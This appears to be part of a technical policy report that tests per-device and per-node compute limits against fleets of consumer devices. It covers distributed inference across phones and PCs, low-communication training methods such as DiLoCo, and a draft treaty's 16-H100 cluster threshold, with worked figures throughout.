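The sum assumes that a million devices do a million times the work of one. Whether they do depends on how well the job can be divided among them. In 1994, about 600 volunteers factored RSA-129, a 129-digit number used to encrypt a message published in 1977. For eight months, their computers searched separately for useful numerical relations and sent them in by email. The last stage combined all the relations in one enormous table, which home computers could not share over the internet at the time, so a single supercomputer did it in about two days.

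Gene Amdahl, a computer designer, described the general problem in 1967. If a share s of a job has to happen in sequence, and the rest divides evenly among N devices, then

speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s) / N)

Suppose a job takes one device 1,000 days, and 1 per cent of it, or ten days' work, has to happen in sequence, while the rest can be divided evenly among devices. A thousand devices finish in about 11 days, and a million finish in about ten days and a minute and a half, so the extra 999,000 devices save about one day. A million devices would be busy at least half the time only if the sequential share were about one millionth or less.

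A per-device limit does constrain the sequential part, since only one device at a time can work on it. If a regulator halves the speed of every device, those ten days become twenty, and adding devices will not shorten them. The operator can avoid this delay by using one fast machine for the sequential part, as the RSA-129 volunteers did, so a single unrestricted server in or near the fleet may help more than thousands of extra phones.

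Communication causes further losses, which depend on how long a device computes between exchanges compared with how long each exchange takes. A SETI@home work unit takes about five seconds to download at 100 KB a second, the speed of the slow link in the earlier example of remote agents. The graphics chip then works for nine minutes, so the ratio of computing time to communication time is over 100 to 1 and the device loses less than 1 per cent of its time. At a ratio of 1 to 1, it would lose half.

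Slowing the devices raises this ratio, which weakens a per-device limit. If a device computes for one second and then exchanges data for one second, each round takes two seconds. At half the speed, the computing takes two seconds and the exchange still takes one, so each round takes three seconds. The fleet keeps two-thirds of its former output even though every chip runs at half its former speed.

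It helps to sort jobs by how often the devices have to exchange results.

| Type of job | Time between exchanges | Examples | How far to trust the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | minutes to days | searching recordings, guessing passwords, separate agents with separate tasks | nearly all of it |
| Loosely coupled | minutes to hours, with devices waiting for one another | simulations in rounds, low-communication training | as an optimistic upper bound |
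| Tightly coupled | a fraction of a second | one large simulation, one AI model split between devices | very little over ordinary internet links |

The COVID-19 research included both independent and loosely coupled work. To find out how the spike opens, Zimmerman and colleagues ran 22 rounds of 22 simulations, ranking the shapes that appeared after each round and starting the next from the most promising ones. Each round had to wait for the previous one to finish, so a million volunteers would have been little help, and the team rented cloud computers from Microsoft instead. Once they had a wide range of starting shapes, they gave the volunteers long simulations that could run independently.

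Churn does more harm when devices have to wait for one another. If they work independently, the fleet loses one work unit when a device drops out. If a step needs all 500 devices and each has a 99 per cent chance of completing its part, the step succeeds less than 1 per cent of the time. Diskin and colleagues, who trained AI models on volunteers' machines, found that with several hundred participants, at least one had network trouble in most steps. They combined results within small groups so that a failure spoiled only one group's work.

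A single protein simulation is tightly coupled, because the force on each atom depends on the positions of other atoms. The program moves every atom forward by 4 millionths of a billionth of a second, recalculates the forces and repeats. Simulating one millisecond takes 250 billion such steps. If several home computers shared the atoms and needed 50 milliseconds to exchange positions after each step, the exchanges alone would take about 400 years.

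Folding@home was possible because its founders found a way to divide the study of protein folding among many computers. Voelz, Pande and Bowman (2023) explain in *Folding@home* that the project treated a small protein as having just two states, unfolded and folded, with a high barrier between them. The project started many short simulations from the unfolded state, rather than following one protein through repeated attempts to cross the barrier, and used the fraction that crossed to calculate the rate of folding. A thousand computers can collect this evidence about a thousand times as fast as one. Some of this speed is lost if the protein must cross two barriers in a row, because each short simulation must cross both by itself. Later methods combined many short simulations into a map of a protein's shapes and the chances of moving between them, which made more complicated proteins practical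 to study.

An assessor should therefore check whether a job that seems tightly coupled can be reformulated. Protein folding seemed impossible to run on home computers until somebody reformulated it. Machine learning methods also differ in how much communication they need. Training one shared model requires participants to communicate constantly, but Diskin and colleagues mention a volunteer project, MLC@Home, whose participants needed no contact because they trained many small models separately.

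### Working back from a total to a limit

A regulator who knows what total to prevent can turn the sum round:

limit per device = total FLOP ÷ (number of devices × seconds × share of time available × share of speed achieved)

Each device in the example fleet has to stay at or below about 2 trillion FLOP/s to keep the fleet's total over 100 days under 10^24 FLOP, a twentieth of the figure for GPT-4. This limit depends heavily on the assumptions.

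| Assumption | Limit per device |
|---|---|
| A million devices, 100 days, 20% available, 30% utilisation | 1.9 trillion FLOP/s |
| The same, but available 60% of the time | 0.64 trillion |
| The same, but with a deadline of one year | 0.53 trillion |
| The same, but with ten million devices | 0.19 trillion |
| A million devices, 100 days, always on at full rated speed | 0.12 trillion |

The per-device limit controls none of the other quantities in the formula. Owners decide how long their devices are on, programmers can raise utilisation, and a popular product can sell ten million units instead of one million. A regulator who wants a guarantee for a million devices, rather than an estimate, has to use the last row.

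Phones passed even the loosest of these limits years ago. Anderson wrote at the end of 2018 that the graphics units in mobile chips could perform up to 4 trillion FLOP/s. In 2023, Apple advertised 35 trillion operations a second for the AI circuits in its iPhone 15 Pro, though at lower precision. Phone makers would have to slow down their new phones to comply.

The limit of 2 trillion FLOP/s would not slow some uses. A model with 8 billion weights takes about 16 billion FLOP per token, two for every weight, so a phone that writes 19 tokens a second needs only 0.3 trillion FLOP/s. Memory would still limit its writing speed. Reading would slow down, because the chip can process many tokens of a document at once, which makes arithmetic speed the constraint. At 30 per cent utilisation, a phone rated at 10 trillion FLOP/s reads a 4,000-token document in about 21 seconds. Under the limit it would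 need nearly two minutes. The limit would also hamper games, video editing and photography, which rely on the same graphics hardware.

### A safety factor of a thousand

One proposal for a regulator who doesn't know how large a fleet will be is to decide how powerful a single computer has to be before it is dangerous, then set the legal limit at least a thousand times lower, because people can join small computers into a cluster. This reasoning is sound as far as it goes, since a limit just below the dangerous level is useless if two permitted machines can together exceed that level.

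The factor of a thousand is harder to defend, because it is a guess about the size of the cluster. Suppose the dangerous level is 80 trillion FLOP/s of useful speed, about the rated speed of one top gaming card. The factor would limit each device to a rated speed of 80 billion FLOP/s. If devices deliver 6 per cent of their rated speed, as in the example, about 17,000 of them would reach the dangerous level on work that divides perfectly. That is a large fleet for most companies, but Folding@home had about a million devices. A million devices under this limit would exceed the dangerous level sixtyfold, and a regulator would need a factor of 60,000 to hold them to that level. For tightly coupled work over home internet connections, a far smaller factor would be enough, since adding devices soon stops helping.

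The margin would greatly restrict what ordinary users can do with their devices. A limit of 80 billion FLOP/s leaves room for email, spreadsheets and most of the web, since the main processor in Anderson's average volunteer computer ran at 16.5 billion. But it rules out almost any modern graphics chip, and it is a fiftieth of the speed Anderson reported for the best mobile chips of 2018. Even at its full rated speed, a phone under this limit would take 13 minutes to read the 4,000-token document and would write five tokens a second. A factor of 60,000 would leave each device with 1.3 billion FLOP/s, a twelfth of the speed of the average volunteer computer's main processor.

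Few people would accept a 13-minute wait when a remote model can read the same document in seconds. A limit this strict could work only alongside tight control of the fleet's outside connections. But the limit would also make that control much harder to maintain, because nearly every useful AI feature on the devices would depend on those connections.

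## Check whether a large model can run across many small devices

A fleet can have enough total memory to hold a model too large for any one of its devices. The operator gives each device a piece of the model, and the devices pass intermediate results to one another for every token. Over ordinary network links, this makes each answer slow. It reduces the fleet's total output much less, because the devices can work on other answers while they wait for messages. An assessor therefore has to estimate both the speed of a single answer and the fleet's total output.

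### Three ways to split a model

A language model is a stack of layers, usually several dozen. Each layer takes a list of several thousand numbers that represents the current token, uses its own weights to compute a new list, and passes that list to the next layer. After the last layer, the model picks the next token, and the process starts again from the first layer.

Most systems that run over ordinary networks split the model by layers, in a pipeline. One device holds the first few layers, its neighbour holds the next few, and so on. Each device sends its neighbour only the list of numbers for the current token, about 25 KB in the eleven-PC system that *Cascadia* describes. The last device sends the chosen token back to the first, so each token takes one message per device.

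The operator can also split every layer, so that each device holds a slice of all of them and all the devices work on the same token at once. This shortens the computing time, but the devices have to combine their partial results about twice per layer before they can continue. *Prima.cpp* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured about 150 ms for each such exchange between home devices. The links had delays of only 3 to 7 ms, but an exchange among all the devices takes much longer than a single message. A model with 70 billion weights needs 160 exchanges per token, which would add 24 seconds. *Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization* (Chen, Duan and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of split only between chips inside one machine, and splits by layers across the internet.

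A mixture-of-experts model can also be split by putting different experts on different devices. *One-Sided Expert-Parallel All-to-All for Mixture-of-Experts Inference over NVLink* (2026) describes the exchange in each expert layer. A device sends the token's numbers to the devices that hold the chosen experts, those devices run the experts, and the sender adds up the results it gets back. According to *Communication-Aware Placement and Pruning for Efficient Mixture-of-Experts Inference* (2026), the traffic depends mainly on how many devices each token is sent to, since two experts on the same device can share one message. *Cascadia* avoids this traffic by keeping all of a layer's experts on the same PC.

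### Forty-two phones

DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion weights, which take up about 336 GB at four bits each. Forty-two devices with 8 GB free on each could hold them, but a working system would need closer to 50 because running the model also takes memory for records of conversations. Suppose the devices are phones in different homes and a message takes 50 ms to get from one to the next. DeepSeek-R1 has 61 layers, 58 of them with experts, so the three splits compare as follows.

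| Split | What crosses the network | How often per token | Waiting per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| By layers | one list of numbers, to the next phone | 42 hops | 2.1 s |
| By experts | a list to each phone with a chosen expert, and a result back | 58 round trips | 5.8 s |
| Within layers | partial results, among all the phones | 122 exchanges | at least 6.1 s |

Splitting by layers is the fastest of these, but network delays still add about 35 minutes to a 1,000-token answer. The model uses about 37 billion of its weights, or 18.5 GB, for each token. A phone can read 77 GB a second from memory, so the 42 phones spend a combined total of about a quarter of a second per token reading weights. That adds about 4 minutes, so the whole answer takes 39 minutes.

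During those 39 minutes the phones are almost always idle, because each one works on a token for less than 6 ms and then waits over two seconds for the next. While it waits, it can process tokens from other conversations. With 100 conversations running at once, each still gets a token every 2.3 seconds, and the chain produces 43 tokens a second in total. The phones become fully busy at about 410 conversations, when the total reaches 175 tokens a second, or 15 million a day.

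Shorter delays speed up each answer but leave that ceiling where it was.

| Delay per hop | Time per token | 1,000-token answer | Conversations needed to keep every phone busy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 ms (between continents) | 4.4 s | 74 min | about 780 |
| 50 ms (between distant homes) | 2.3 s | 39 min | about 410 |
| 5 ms (Wi-Fi in one building) | 0.45 s | 7.5 min | about 80 |
| 0.5 ms (wired local network) | 0.26 s | 4.4 min | about 46 |

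From the top row to the bottom, a single answer becomes 17 times as fast, while the maximum total stays at 175 tokens a second. These best-case figures assume identical phones, no lost messages and enough spare memory for every conversation. At 25 KB per message, 175 tokens a second would require each link to carry about 34 megabits a second, which is within the 60 megabits a second that Epoch AI gives as a typical home connection's upload speed. Phones that share one Wi-Fi router would reach a limit sooner, because every token requires 42 separate wireless messages totaling about 1 MB. A router that carries 500 megabits a second could support at most 60 tokens a second.

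For an agent, the delay adds up over many steps. Coding agents in *TraceLab* wrote a median of 214 tokens per step, which would take these phones over eight minutes at 50 ms a hop and about a minute and a half at 5 ms. A 50-step job would take about seven hours over the internet. That is too slow for live conversation, but the fleet could run hundreds of such jobs overnight.

### What working systems have achieved

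Petals, a system that runs on volunteers' machines, was an early demonstration that a large model can run across many computers. A user's computer finds a chain of machines that together hold all the model's layers and sends its text through them (*Petals*, 2022). Each machine keeps its part of the conversation record for the next token. In *Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over The Internet*, Borzunov, Ryabinin and colleagues (2023) ran BLOOM, a model with 176 billion weights, on 14 servers in Europe and North America, and it generated 0.83 tokens a second.

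They also tested different network conditions with twelve simulated servers. Cutting the bandwidth from 1,000 to 100 megabits a second left the speed of a single answer unchanged at 1.24 tokens a second. Raising the round-trip delay from under 5 ms to 100 ms reduced that speed to 0.57 tokens a second.

Later systems ran large models across home and office devices. Li and colleagues ran a 70-billion-weight model on a Mac, a laptop, a desktop and a phone, at 0.67 seconds per token. The desktop alone took 10 seconds per token because it had to read much of the model from disk. *Pre-Compiled Pipeline Shards for Distributed LLM Inference on Intel AI PC Fleets* (Berenbaum and Venkatachalam, 2026) put a model of the same size on four PCs that could reach one another only through a relay server. *Cascadia* put Inkling, a mixture-of-experts model with 975 billion weights, on eleven PCs with 64 GB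 each.

The fastest small cluster used expensive machines and special cables. Geerling (2025), in *1.5 TB of VRAM on Mac Studio*, tested four Mac Studios worth nearly $40,000, with a new link feature that cut the delay from 300 microseconds to under 50. On one large model, software that used the feature became faster as Geerling added Macs, while software that spread the model's layers across the machines without it became slower. AppleInsider's *AI calculations on Mac cluster gets a big boost* reports that a version of DeepSeek with 671 billion weights generated 21.1 tokens a second on one Mac, 27.8 on two and 32.5 on four. The cluster was unstable, and Geerling had to restart it often.

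| System | Devices and links | Weights in the model | One answer (tokens/s) | All answers together (tokens/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petals, Borzunov and colleagues | 14 servers on two continents, internet | 176 billion | 0.83 | not reported |
| Li and colleagues | three computers and a phone, Wi-Fi | 70 billion | 1.5 | not reported |
| AppleInsider | four Mac Studios, special cables | 1 trillion | 28.3 | not reported |
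| Chen and colleagues | three gaming graphics cards, links slowed to 20 megabits/s | 30 billion | about 2, with 32 running | 67 |
| Berenbaum and Venkatachalam | four PCs, relay server | 70 billion | 1.7, or 5.4 with guessing ahead | 6.4, with 2 running |
| *Cascadia* | eleven PCs, wired office network | 975 billion | 5.7, with guessing ahead | 60, with 88 running |

*Cascadia* is the closest of these to the 42 phones, and it shows the same gap between the two speeds. A single conversation got 5.7 tokens a second. With 88 running at once, each got only 0.7, but their total was ten times the speed of the single conversation. Counting the time spent reading prompts, the total was 47 tokens a second.

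Chen and colleagues designed their system for work that can wait, such as processing a large set of documents, and judged it by total output. They also found that network transfers took 57 per cent of the time when Petals ran on three machines in Maryland, North Carolina and Pennsylvania, compared with 18 per cent when the machines were in one data centre.

A large fleet can form many chains, each running its own copy of the model. For example, 10,000 phones could form 238 chains of 42. Shorter chains are better, and *Parallax* (Tong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a planner that uses as few devices as possible for each copy and makes as many copies as memory allows. On seven gaming graphics cards in separate data centres, about 10 ms apart, the system handled up to 3.6 times as many requests a second as an earlier one.

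Setting up a chain takes some skill and patience. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes how one developer tried to split a model of about 30 billion weights between laptops over Wi-Fi. The setup worked for chat, but the developer doubted it would suit an agent that has to call the model repeatedly. Even after a small configuration change, the main laptop had to resend 8.7 GB of weights to its helper, which took about five minutes. Each of the 42 phones would likewise have to download its 8 GB before starting, which would take about 11 minutes at 100 megabits a second.

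### What shortens the wait

The most effective remedy is to guess several tokens ahead, a method called speculative decoding. A small model on the first device proposes the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one trip through the chain. It keeps the guesses that match its own choices and discards the rest, so the text is the same as it would have been without guessing. *Speculative Decoding in Decentralized LLM Inference* (2025) gives a formula for the waiting time this saves on each token:

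saving = (N − 1) × t × (k − 1) / k

Here N is the number of devices, t is the delay per link and k is the number of tokens checked in each trip. With 42 phones, a delay of 50 ms per link and four tokens confirmed per trip, the saving is about 1.5 seconds per token, or over 25 minutes for a 1,000-token answer.

Making ten guesses at a time tripled the speed of Berenbaum and Venkatachalam's 70-billion-weight model, from 1.74 to 5.42 tokens a second. Fifteen guesses at a time worked less well because more of them were wrong. The gain also depends on network delay. In a test with a smaller model split into three parts, guessing made answers four times as fast with a simulated delay of 100 ms per hop, but only 1.4 times as fast without it.

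Chen and colleagues found that guessing can slow a model down when many conversations share slow links. Each guess adds a list of numbers to the message, whether or not the guess is right, so a batch of 32 conversations can overload a home connection. Their system stops guessing when the bandwidth is too low for guessing to help. An operator can therefore use guessing to speed up one urgent answer, but can't count on the same gain in total output.

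Mixture-of-experts models also help, because the devices read only the chosen experts for each token. If DeepSeek-R1 used all its weights every time, the phones would take 4.4 seconds per token instead of a quarter of a second. The saving may be smaller in practice. *Does Mixture-of-Experts Actually Help Inference on Consumer and Edge Hardware?* (Alfarizy, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) found that the resources needed to run a model followed its total number of weights, though it tested only one such model on two devices. The fleet still has to store every expert, so the number of phones stays the same.

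Compressing the messages helps only if bandwidth is the problem. On Berenbaum and Venkatachalam's Wi-Fi network, a 16 KB message took about 6.5 ms to make a round trip, and sending the data took less than 0.2 ms of that. Halving the message didn't help, and cutting it to a quarter of its size damaged the model's output. When asked about the capital of France, the model listed four European capitals.

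They gained much more by shrinking the last message in the chain. The final device had been returning a score for each of 128,256 possible tokens, about 500 KB. When it returned only the best token and its probability, a two-PC system using the relay server went from 2.8 to 22.9 tokens a second. Chen and colleagues raised total output by 18 per cent on links of 20 megabits a second by compressing the messages without losing any information. Combining this with smaller batches, so that the devices could compute and send at the same time, raised output by 76 per cent.

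### What lengthens it

When a device drops out, the chain loses its layers and its part of the conversation record. A 1,000-token answer from 42 phones takes 42,000 messages. If one message in 10,000 failed, there would be about four failures per answer on average. Fewer than 2 per cent of answers would finish without a failure, so starting again after each one would be impractical.

Borzunov and colleagues solved this by having the user's computer keep a copy of everything it sends to each part of the chain. If a server disappears, a replacement with the same layers rebuilds the lost record from the copy. They tested this on a small model writing 1,024 tokens. When one message in a thousand failed, the speed fell from 10.7 to 7.8 tokens a second. The speed of a system that restarted after each failure fell from 15.5 to 0.5. The method needs spare devices that hold the same layers, so a fleet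 of unreliable phones needs well over 42 phones for each chain.

A slow device slows the whole chain, since every token has to pass through it. Planning software can give slow devices fewer layers or leave them out. Li and colleagues' planner removes any device too weak to justify the extra hop. For models under about 14 billion weights, it removed every device except the desktop, which could hold the whole model on its graphics card.

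Longer conversations need more memory and more computing. For an older model the size of GPT-3, Borzunov and colleagues calculate that the record of 2,048 tokens takes up 9.6 GB, more than one of the phones has free. Newer models store much less per token, but the record still grows with every token. *Cascadia* tested prompts of up to 64,000 tokens, each with a hidden code, and the model recovered the code in all 19 measured answers. The wait for the first token grew faster than prompt length because of a slow software step that ran on the main processor. Better programming could speed up that step, and the PCs had memory to spare.

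### What each kind of limit changes

The memory available on each device determines how many devices the chain needs. If each phone had 4 GB free instead of 8, the chain would need 84 phones, and the 39-minute answer would take 74 minutes. With 64 GB per device, the chain would need only six devices, and the answer would take nine minutes. But a tighter memory limit doesn't reduce the total output per phone, because each phone has fewer weights to read for every token. A tighter limit therefore slows down urgent work but does little to prevent work that can wait until morning.

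The chain is worth building for its total output, but for a single answer, one device that reads the model's weights from storage can be as fast. The iPhone in Willison's report ran a 397-billion-weight model alone at 0.6 tokens a second, slightly faster than the 42 phones working on a single answer at 50 ms a hop. The models differ in size, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a patient user with one question may gain nothing from pooling phones over the internet.

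Arithmetic speed matters least when the model is generating text. Borzunov and colleagues point out that a single gaming graphics card, the RTX 3070, can do the arithmetic for a BLOOM token in under a second, but that holding the model in memory without compression would take 44 of them. In the phone example, each token takes about 74 billion FLOP. The safety factor of a thousand used earlier gave a limit of 80 billion FLOP/s per device. Under that limit, the 39-minute answer would take about 50 minutes, and the chain's highest total output would fall from 175 to 45 tokens a second, which is still about a quarter of the original.

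The exception is reading a long prompt, where arithmetic speed is the limit. An agent that starts with 119,000 tokens of history would wait a little over a minute if each phone reached 3 trillion FLOP/s, and about 44 minutes under the strict limit. A single faster machine can do this part instead. Clark, in *Import AI 432*, describes a pair of desktop computers in which an Nvidia machine reads the prompt and streams the resulting record to a Mac, which writes the answer. Willison, in *NVIDIA DGX Spark Apple Mac Studio*, reports that the Nvidia machine has about four times the arithmetic speed and the Mac has three times the memory bandwidth. On a prompt of 8,192 tokens, the pair was 2.8 times as fast as the Mac alone.

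A limit on each device's connection would slow the chain far more than a limit on its chip. The cap of 100 KB a second considered earlier would hardly delay an answer from a remote model, but in the chain, each 25 KB message would take a quarter of a second to send. Each token would then take over 12 seconds, and a 1,000-token answer about three and a half hours. Even working on many answers at once, the whole chain could write at most four tokens a second.

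## Check whether the fleet could train a new model

A fleet needs to train its own model only if no published model is good enough, for example because a treaty had stopped companies from releasing stronger ones. During training, the devices must repeatedly exchange data to keep their results consistent, which long kept large training runs inside data centres. Since 2023, researchers have cut the amount of data exchanged by a factor of thousands, and groups scattered across the internet have trained models with up to 72 billion weights.

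### Why ordinary training needs fast links

Training adjusts a model's weights in many small steps. In each step, the model predicts every next token in a batch of text, and the training program works out how a slight change to each weight would have improved the predictions. The result, called the gradient, has one number for every weight, so it is about as large as the model itself. The program uses the gradient to adjust the weights, then moves on to the next batch.

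The simplest way to share the work is data parallelism. Every node, which may be one device or a small group of chips, holds a full copy of the model and computes a gradient from its own part of the batch. The nodes then average their gradients, so all the copies get the same update and stay identical. No node can start the next step until it has the average.

Epoch AI calculated how long it would take to train a model like DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights, over home internet connections. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens in batches of 63 million, which is about 235,000 steps. In each step, every node has to send and receive 671 billion 32-bit numbers. At 60 megabits a second that takes about eight days, so the whole run would take about 5,000 years. Changing the speed of the chips would not change that figure much.

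Latency, which caused most of the wait when 42 phones shared a model, hardly matters here, because a 50-millisecond delay is tiny compared with eight days of sending data. Making training practical required smaller or less frequent exchanges, and engineers have achieved both.

### How low-communication training works

The best-known method is DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training, which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023. One round goes like this:

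1. All the nodes start with the same weights. Each trains alone on its own share of the text for a fixed number of steps, typically between 30 and 500.
2. Each node subtracts its new weights from the ones it started with. The difference sums up everything the node learned in the round.
3. The nodes exchange these differences, average them, and use the average to update the shared weights.
4. Every node replaces its own weights with the shared ones and begins the next round.

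In its simplest form, the update in the third step is

new weights = old weights − α × average of (old weights − each node's weights)

With α set to 1, the new weights are the average of the nodes' weights. DiLoCo usually adds momentum, so each update continues partly in the direction of earlier ones. This gives a better model than plain averaging.

Even with less frequent exchanges, training would need more bandwidth than home connections provide. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, simulated the bandwidth needed to keep chips busy half the time while training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3. Ordinary training needed 324 gigabits a second. Exchanging once every 300 steps reduced this to 1.7 gigabits a second, still almost thirty times a typical home upload speed.

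The next saving comes from compressing the differences. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a run where each node divided its list of differences into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sent only the 64 largest from each block. It used two bits for each value and 12 bits for its position, which reduced each block from 131,072 bits to 896, a factor of 146. The node kept what it had not sent and added most of it to the next round's differences, so it eventually sent small corrections that kept recurring.

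The nodes in that run exchanged data once every 30 steps, so the two reductions together cut the traffic by a factor of about 4,400. The same factor would reduce Epoch AI's figure of 5,000 years for sending the data to just over a year.

*Streaming DiLoCo*, a later version, also lets the chips keep training while the data travels. It divides the weights into fragments and exchanges them one at a time. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), a Google team used 24 fragments, sent one at every step, and allowed two steps for the merged result to come back.

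To handle slow and broken nodes, the same team used a central program that merges whatever updates have arrived and gives more weight to those from nodes that have processed more text. In one test, eight nodes used two generations of Google's chips that ran at different speeds. When the program waited for all eight, the system did useful work 84 per cent of the time. When it merged each update as it came in, the chips were never idle, but the model was worse. Allowing a short grace period for late updates kept the chips fully busy and restored most of the lost quality.

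### What the savings cost

When nodes train separately, their copies of the model diverge, and averaging their different improvements is usually worse than making one improvement based on all the data. Charles and colleagues measured this effect by the model's loss, a score for how badly it predicts unseen text. With eight nodes, the loss was 3.9 per cent higher than in ordinary training for a model of 35 million weights, but only 1.1 per cent higher for a model of 2.4 billion. At 10 billion weights, they tested up to four nodes. The loss was slightly lower than in ordinary training with two nodes and 0.3 per cent higher with four.

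Closing a 1 per cent gap in loss takes a lot of extra computing. Epoch AI calculates from these results that going from one node to eight is like losing a third of the compute, so the operator needs about 1.5 times as much to train an equally good model. If every further eightfold increase in nodes raised the compute needed by the same factor, 10,000 nodes would need about six times the compute of a single data centre. This estimate extrapolates far beyond the data, which stop at eight nodes.

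The loss of quality from training across many nodes may be shrinking. The Google team found that eight nodes matched ordinary training on models of up to 9 billion weights. *SPICE* (2026) describes a method in which each node sends fewer numbers to more neighbours and reports that this limits the loss of quality as the number of copies grows.

### What people have trained over the internet

The table lists the main runs with published figures. The FLOP totals for the Pluralis runs, including Node0, come from the usual rule of six operations per weight per token.

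| Run | Date | Weights | Tokens | FLOP | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | up to 14 nodes of eight H100s |
| Node0-7.5B | September 2025 | 7.5 billion | 37 billion | 1.6 × 10^21 | over 1,700 consumer graphics chips |
| Covenant-72B | March 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | 17 nodes on average, at least 70 in all |
| Pluralis-8B | May 2026 | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10^22 | 330 nodes, mostly consumer graphics cards |
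| Pluralis-13B | September 2026 | 13 billion | 62 billion | 4.9 × 10^21 | not stated |

The company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 using DiLoCo with 100 steps between exchanges. The nodes trained for about 38 minutes and then exchanged data for over eight minutes, so they spent 82 per cent of the time training. The nodes for Covenant-72B, a model seven times as large, trained for 20 minutes and then exchanged data for 70 seconds, so they spent 94.5 per cent of the time training.

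Lidin and colleagues give the connection limits as 500 megabits a second for downloads and 110 for uploads. But a compressed update is about 2 GB, and each node had to download up to nineteen of them. Doing that in the 70 seconds would take over 4 gigabits a second, far more than the stated limit. The limits may have applied to each of a node's eight chips rather than to the whole node. Either way, each node's downloads grow with the number of nodes when every node fetches every other node's update, so a fleet of thousands would have to combine updates in stages.

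Covenant-72B is about as good as Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023 after training it in a data centre on nearly twice as much text. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic subjects, Covenant-72B scored 67.1 per cent and Llama 2 scored 65.6. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, Covenant-72B scored 80.6 per cent and Llama 2 scored 84.3.

A large FLOP total does not guarantee a good model. Consilience, a 40-billion-weight model that Nous Research trained over the internet on 1.2 trillion tokens, scored 24.2 per cent on MMLU in the same comparison, slightly below the 25 per cent expected from random guessing.

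The Pluralis runs are much smaller, but they come closest to a fleet of ordinary devices because most participants supplied a single consumer card. Pluralis' *What is Agora?* describes the 13-billion-weight run as a test of new software, which explains why it used so little text.

### Why Epoch AI doubts that such networks will reach the frontier

In December 2025, Epoch AI concluded that frontier-scale training over the internet was probably feasible, but nobody was likely to gather enough chips for it before 2030. The largest internet training runs at the time had used about a thousandth of the compute used to train a frontier model such as Grok 4. Their compute had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier models. If both trends held, internet training would catch up in about five and a half years.

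Epoch AI doubts that the twentyfold growth can last that long. A network as large as Folding@home at its peak could perform about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, enough to train GPT-4 but not a frontier model of 2025. Bitcoin's network has equipment worth around $30 billion, and the same money spent on AI chips could pay for a training run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP. These comparisons suggest that networks could grow 30 to 3,000 times larger. But companies with that much money prefer to build data centres, where they lose less efficiency to communication.

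The 2026 runs fit this view. Twentyfold growth would have produced a run of around 10^25 FLOP by the end of the year, but the largest run in the table is a twentieth of that.

A fixed total is much closer, since Covenant-72B has already used about half of 10^24 FLOP.

### A limit of sixteen H100s per node

The clearest test of a limit on each node comes from a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). It was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that wants to halt the development of superhuman AI. The treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 FLOP and further training of existing models that uses more than 10^23 FLOP. It would also require owners to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. Chips would count as one cluster if they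 are in the same place, if the links between them total more than 25 gigabits a second, or if they work together over a network.

The last condition already makes a large training run across many small clusters illegal. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026), who works at MIRI, used a simulation to test whether such a run would be possible if every node stayed at or below 16 H100-equivalents. The simulated nodes have ordinary internet connections (100 megabits a second, with a 100-millisecond delay) and can run for about two years. For each total amount of training compute, the simulation finds the cheapest hardware that would be enough.

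| Target | Nodes | Weights | Efficiency | Overtraining factor | Equivalent FLOP in one data centre | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 2 | 91 billion | 0.80 | 0.98 | 1.3 × 10^24 | $1.6 million |
| 10^25 FLOP | 34 | 160 billion | 0.37 | 0.63 | 6.4 × 10^24 | $31 million |
| GPT-4 (2.1 × 10^25) | 101 | 160 billion | 0.26 | 0.37 | 7.8 × 10^24 | $91 million |
| Llama 3.1 405B (3.8 × 10^25) | 625 | 250 billion | 0.15 | 0.32 | 1.2 × 10^25 | $441 million |
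| 10^26 FLOP | 4,706 | 180 billion | 0.39 | 0.21 | 2.1 × 10^25 | $3.8 billion |

The 10^25 row shows how the calculation works. Each of the 34 nodes is rated at about 32 quadrillion 8-bit operations a second, so together they could perform 6.9 × 10^25 operations in two years. The results imply that the chips reach about 40 per cent of their rated speed, which leaves 2.8 × 10^25. Multiplying by the efficiency of 0.37 gives the target of 10^25, the compute a single data centre would need for the same training. The overtraining factor reduces this to 6.4 × 10^24.

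The efficiency is itself a product of up to four factors:

- Training alone between exchanges costs little. The factor is 1 − a × log10(H), where H is the number of steps between exchanges and a shrinks as models grow. For a model of 250 billion weights, a is about 0.05, so exchanging every 50 steps gives roughly 0.91.
- Compressing the updates 150 times costs about 1 per cent, an estimate based on Covenant-72B.
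- Averaging many copies costs the most. This factor ranges from 0.90 with few copies down to 0.15 with hundreds, and it is the loss that methods such as SPICE try to reduce.
- If several nodes share one copy of the model, they also have to compress the intermediate results that they pass along. The 10^26 row uses pairs of nodes in this way, which halves the number of copies.

Limited memory leads to overtraining. For any amount of compute, the best balance between model size and training text is roughly 20 tokens per weight. A node has to store each weight along with its gradient and the optimiser's records, for which Rahman's configurations allow 14 to 16 bytes per weight, compared with half a byte for running a model at four bits. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 GB of memory, enough to train about 91 billion weights at 14 bytes each. Once the model fills the node, extra compute can only go into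 training on more text, which helps less and less.

In the 10^25 row, the model would train on about 29 trillion tokens, seven times the ideal amount and twice as many as DeepSeek-V3. Rahman assumes that the operator can find that much good text. The overtraining factor may penalize mild overtraining too heavily, since developers often overtrain small models deliberately because they are cheaper to run.

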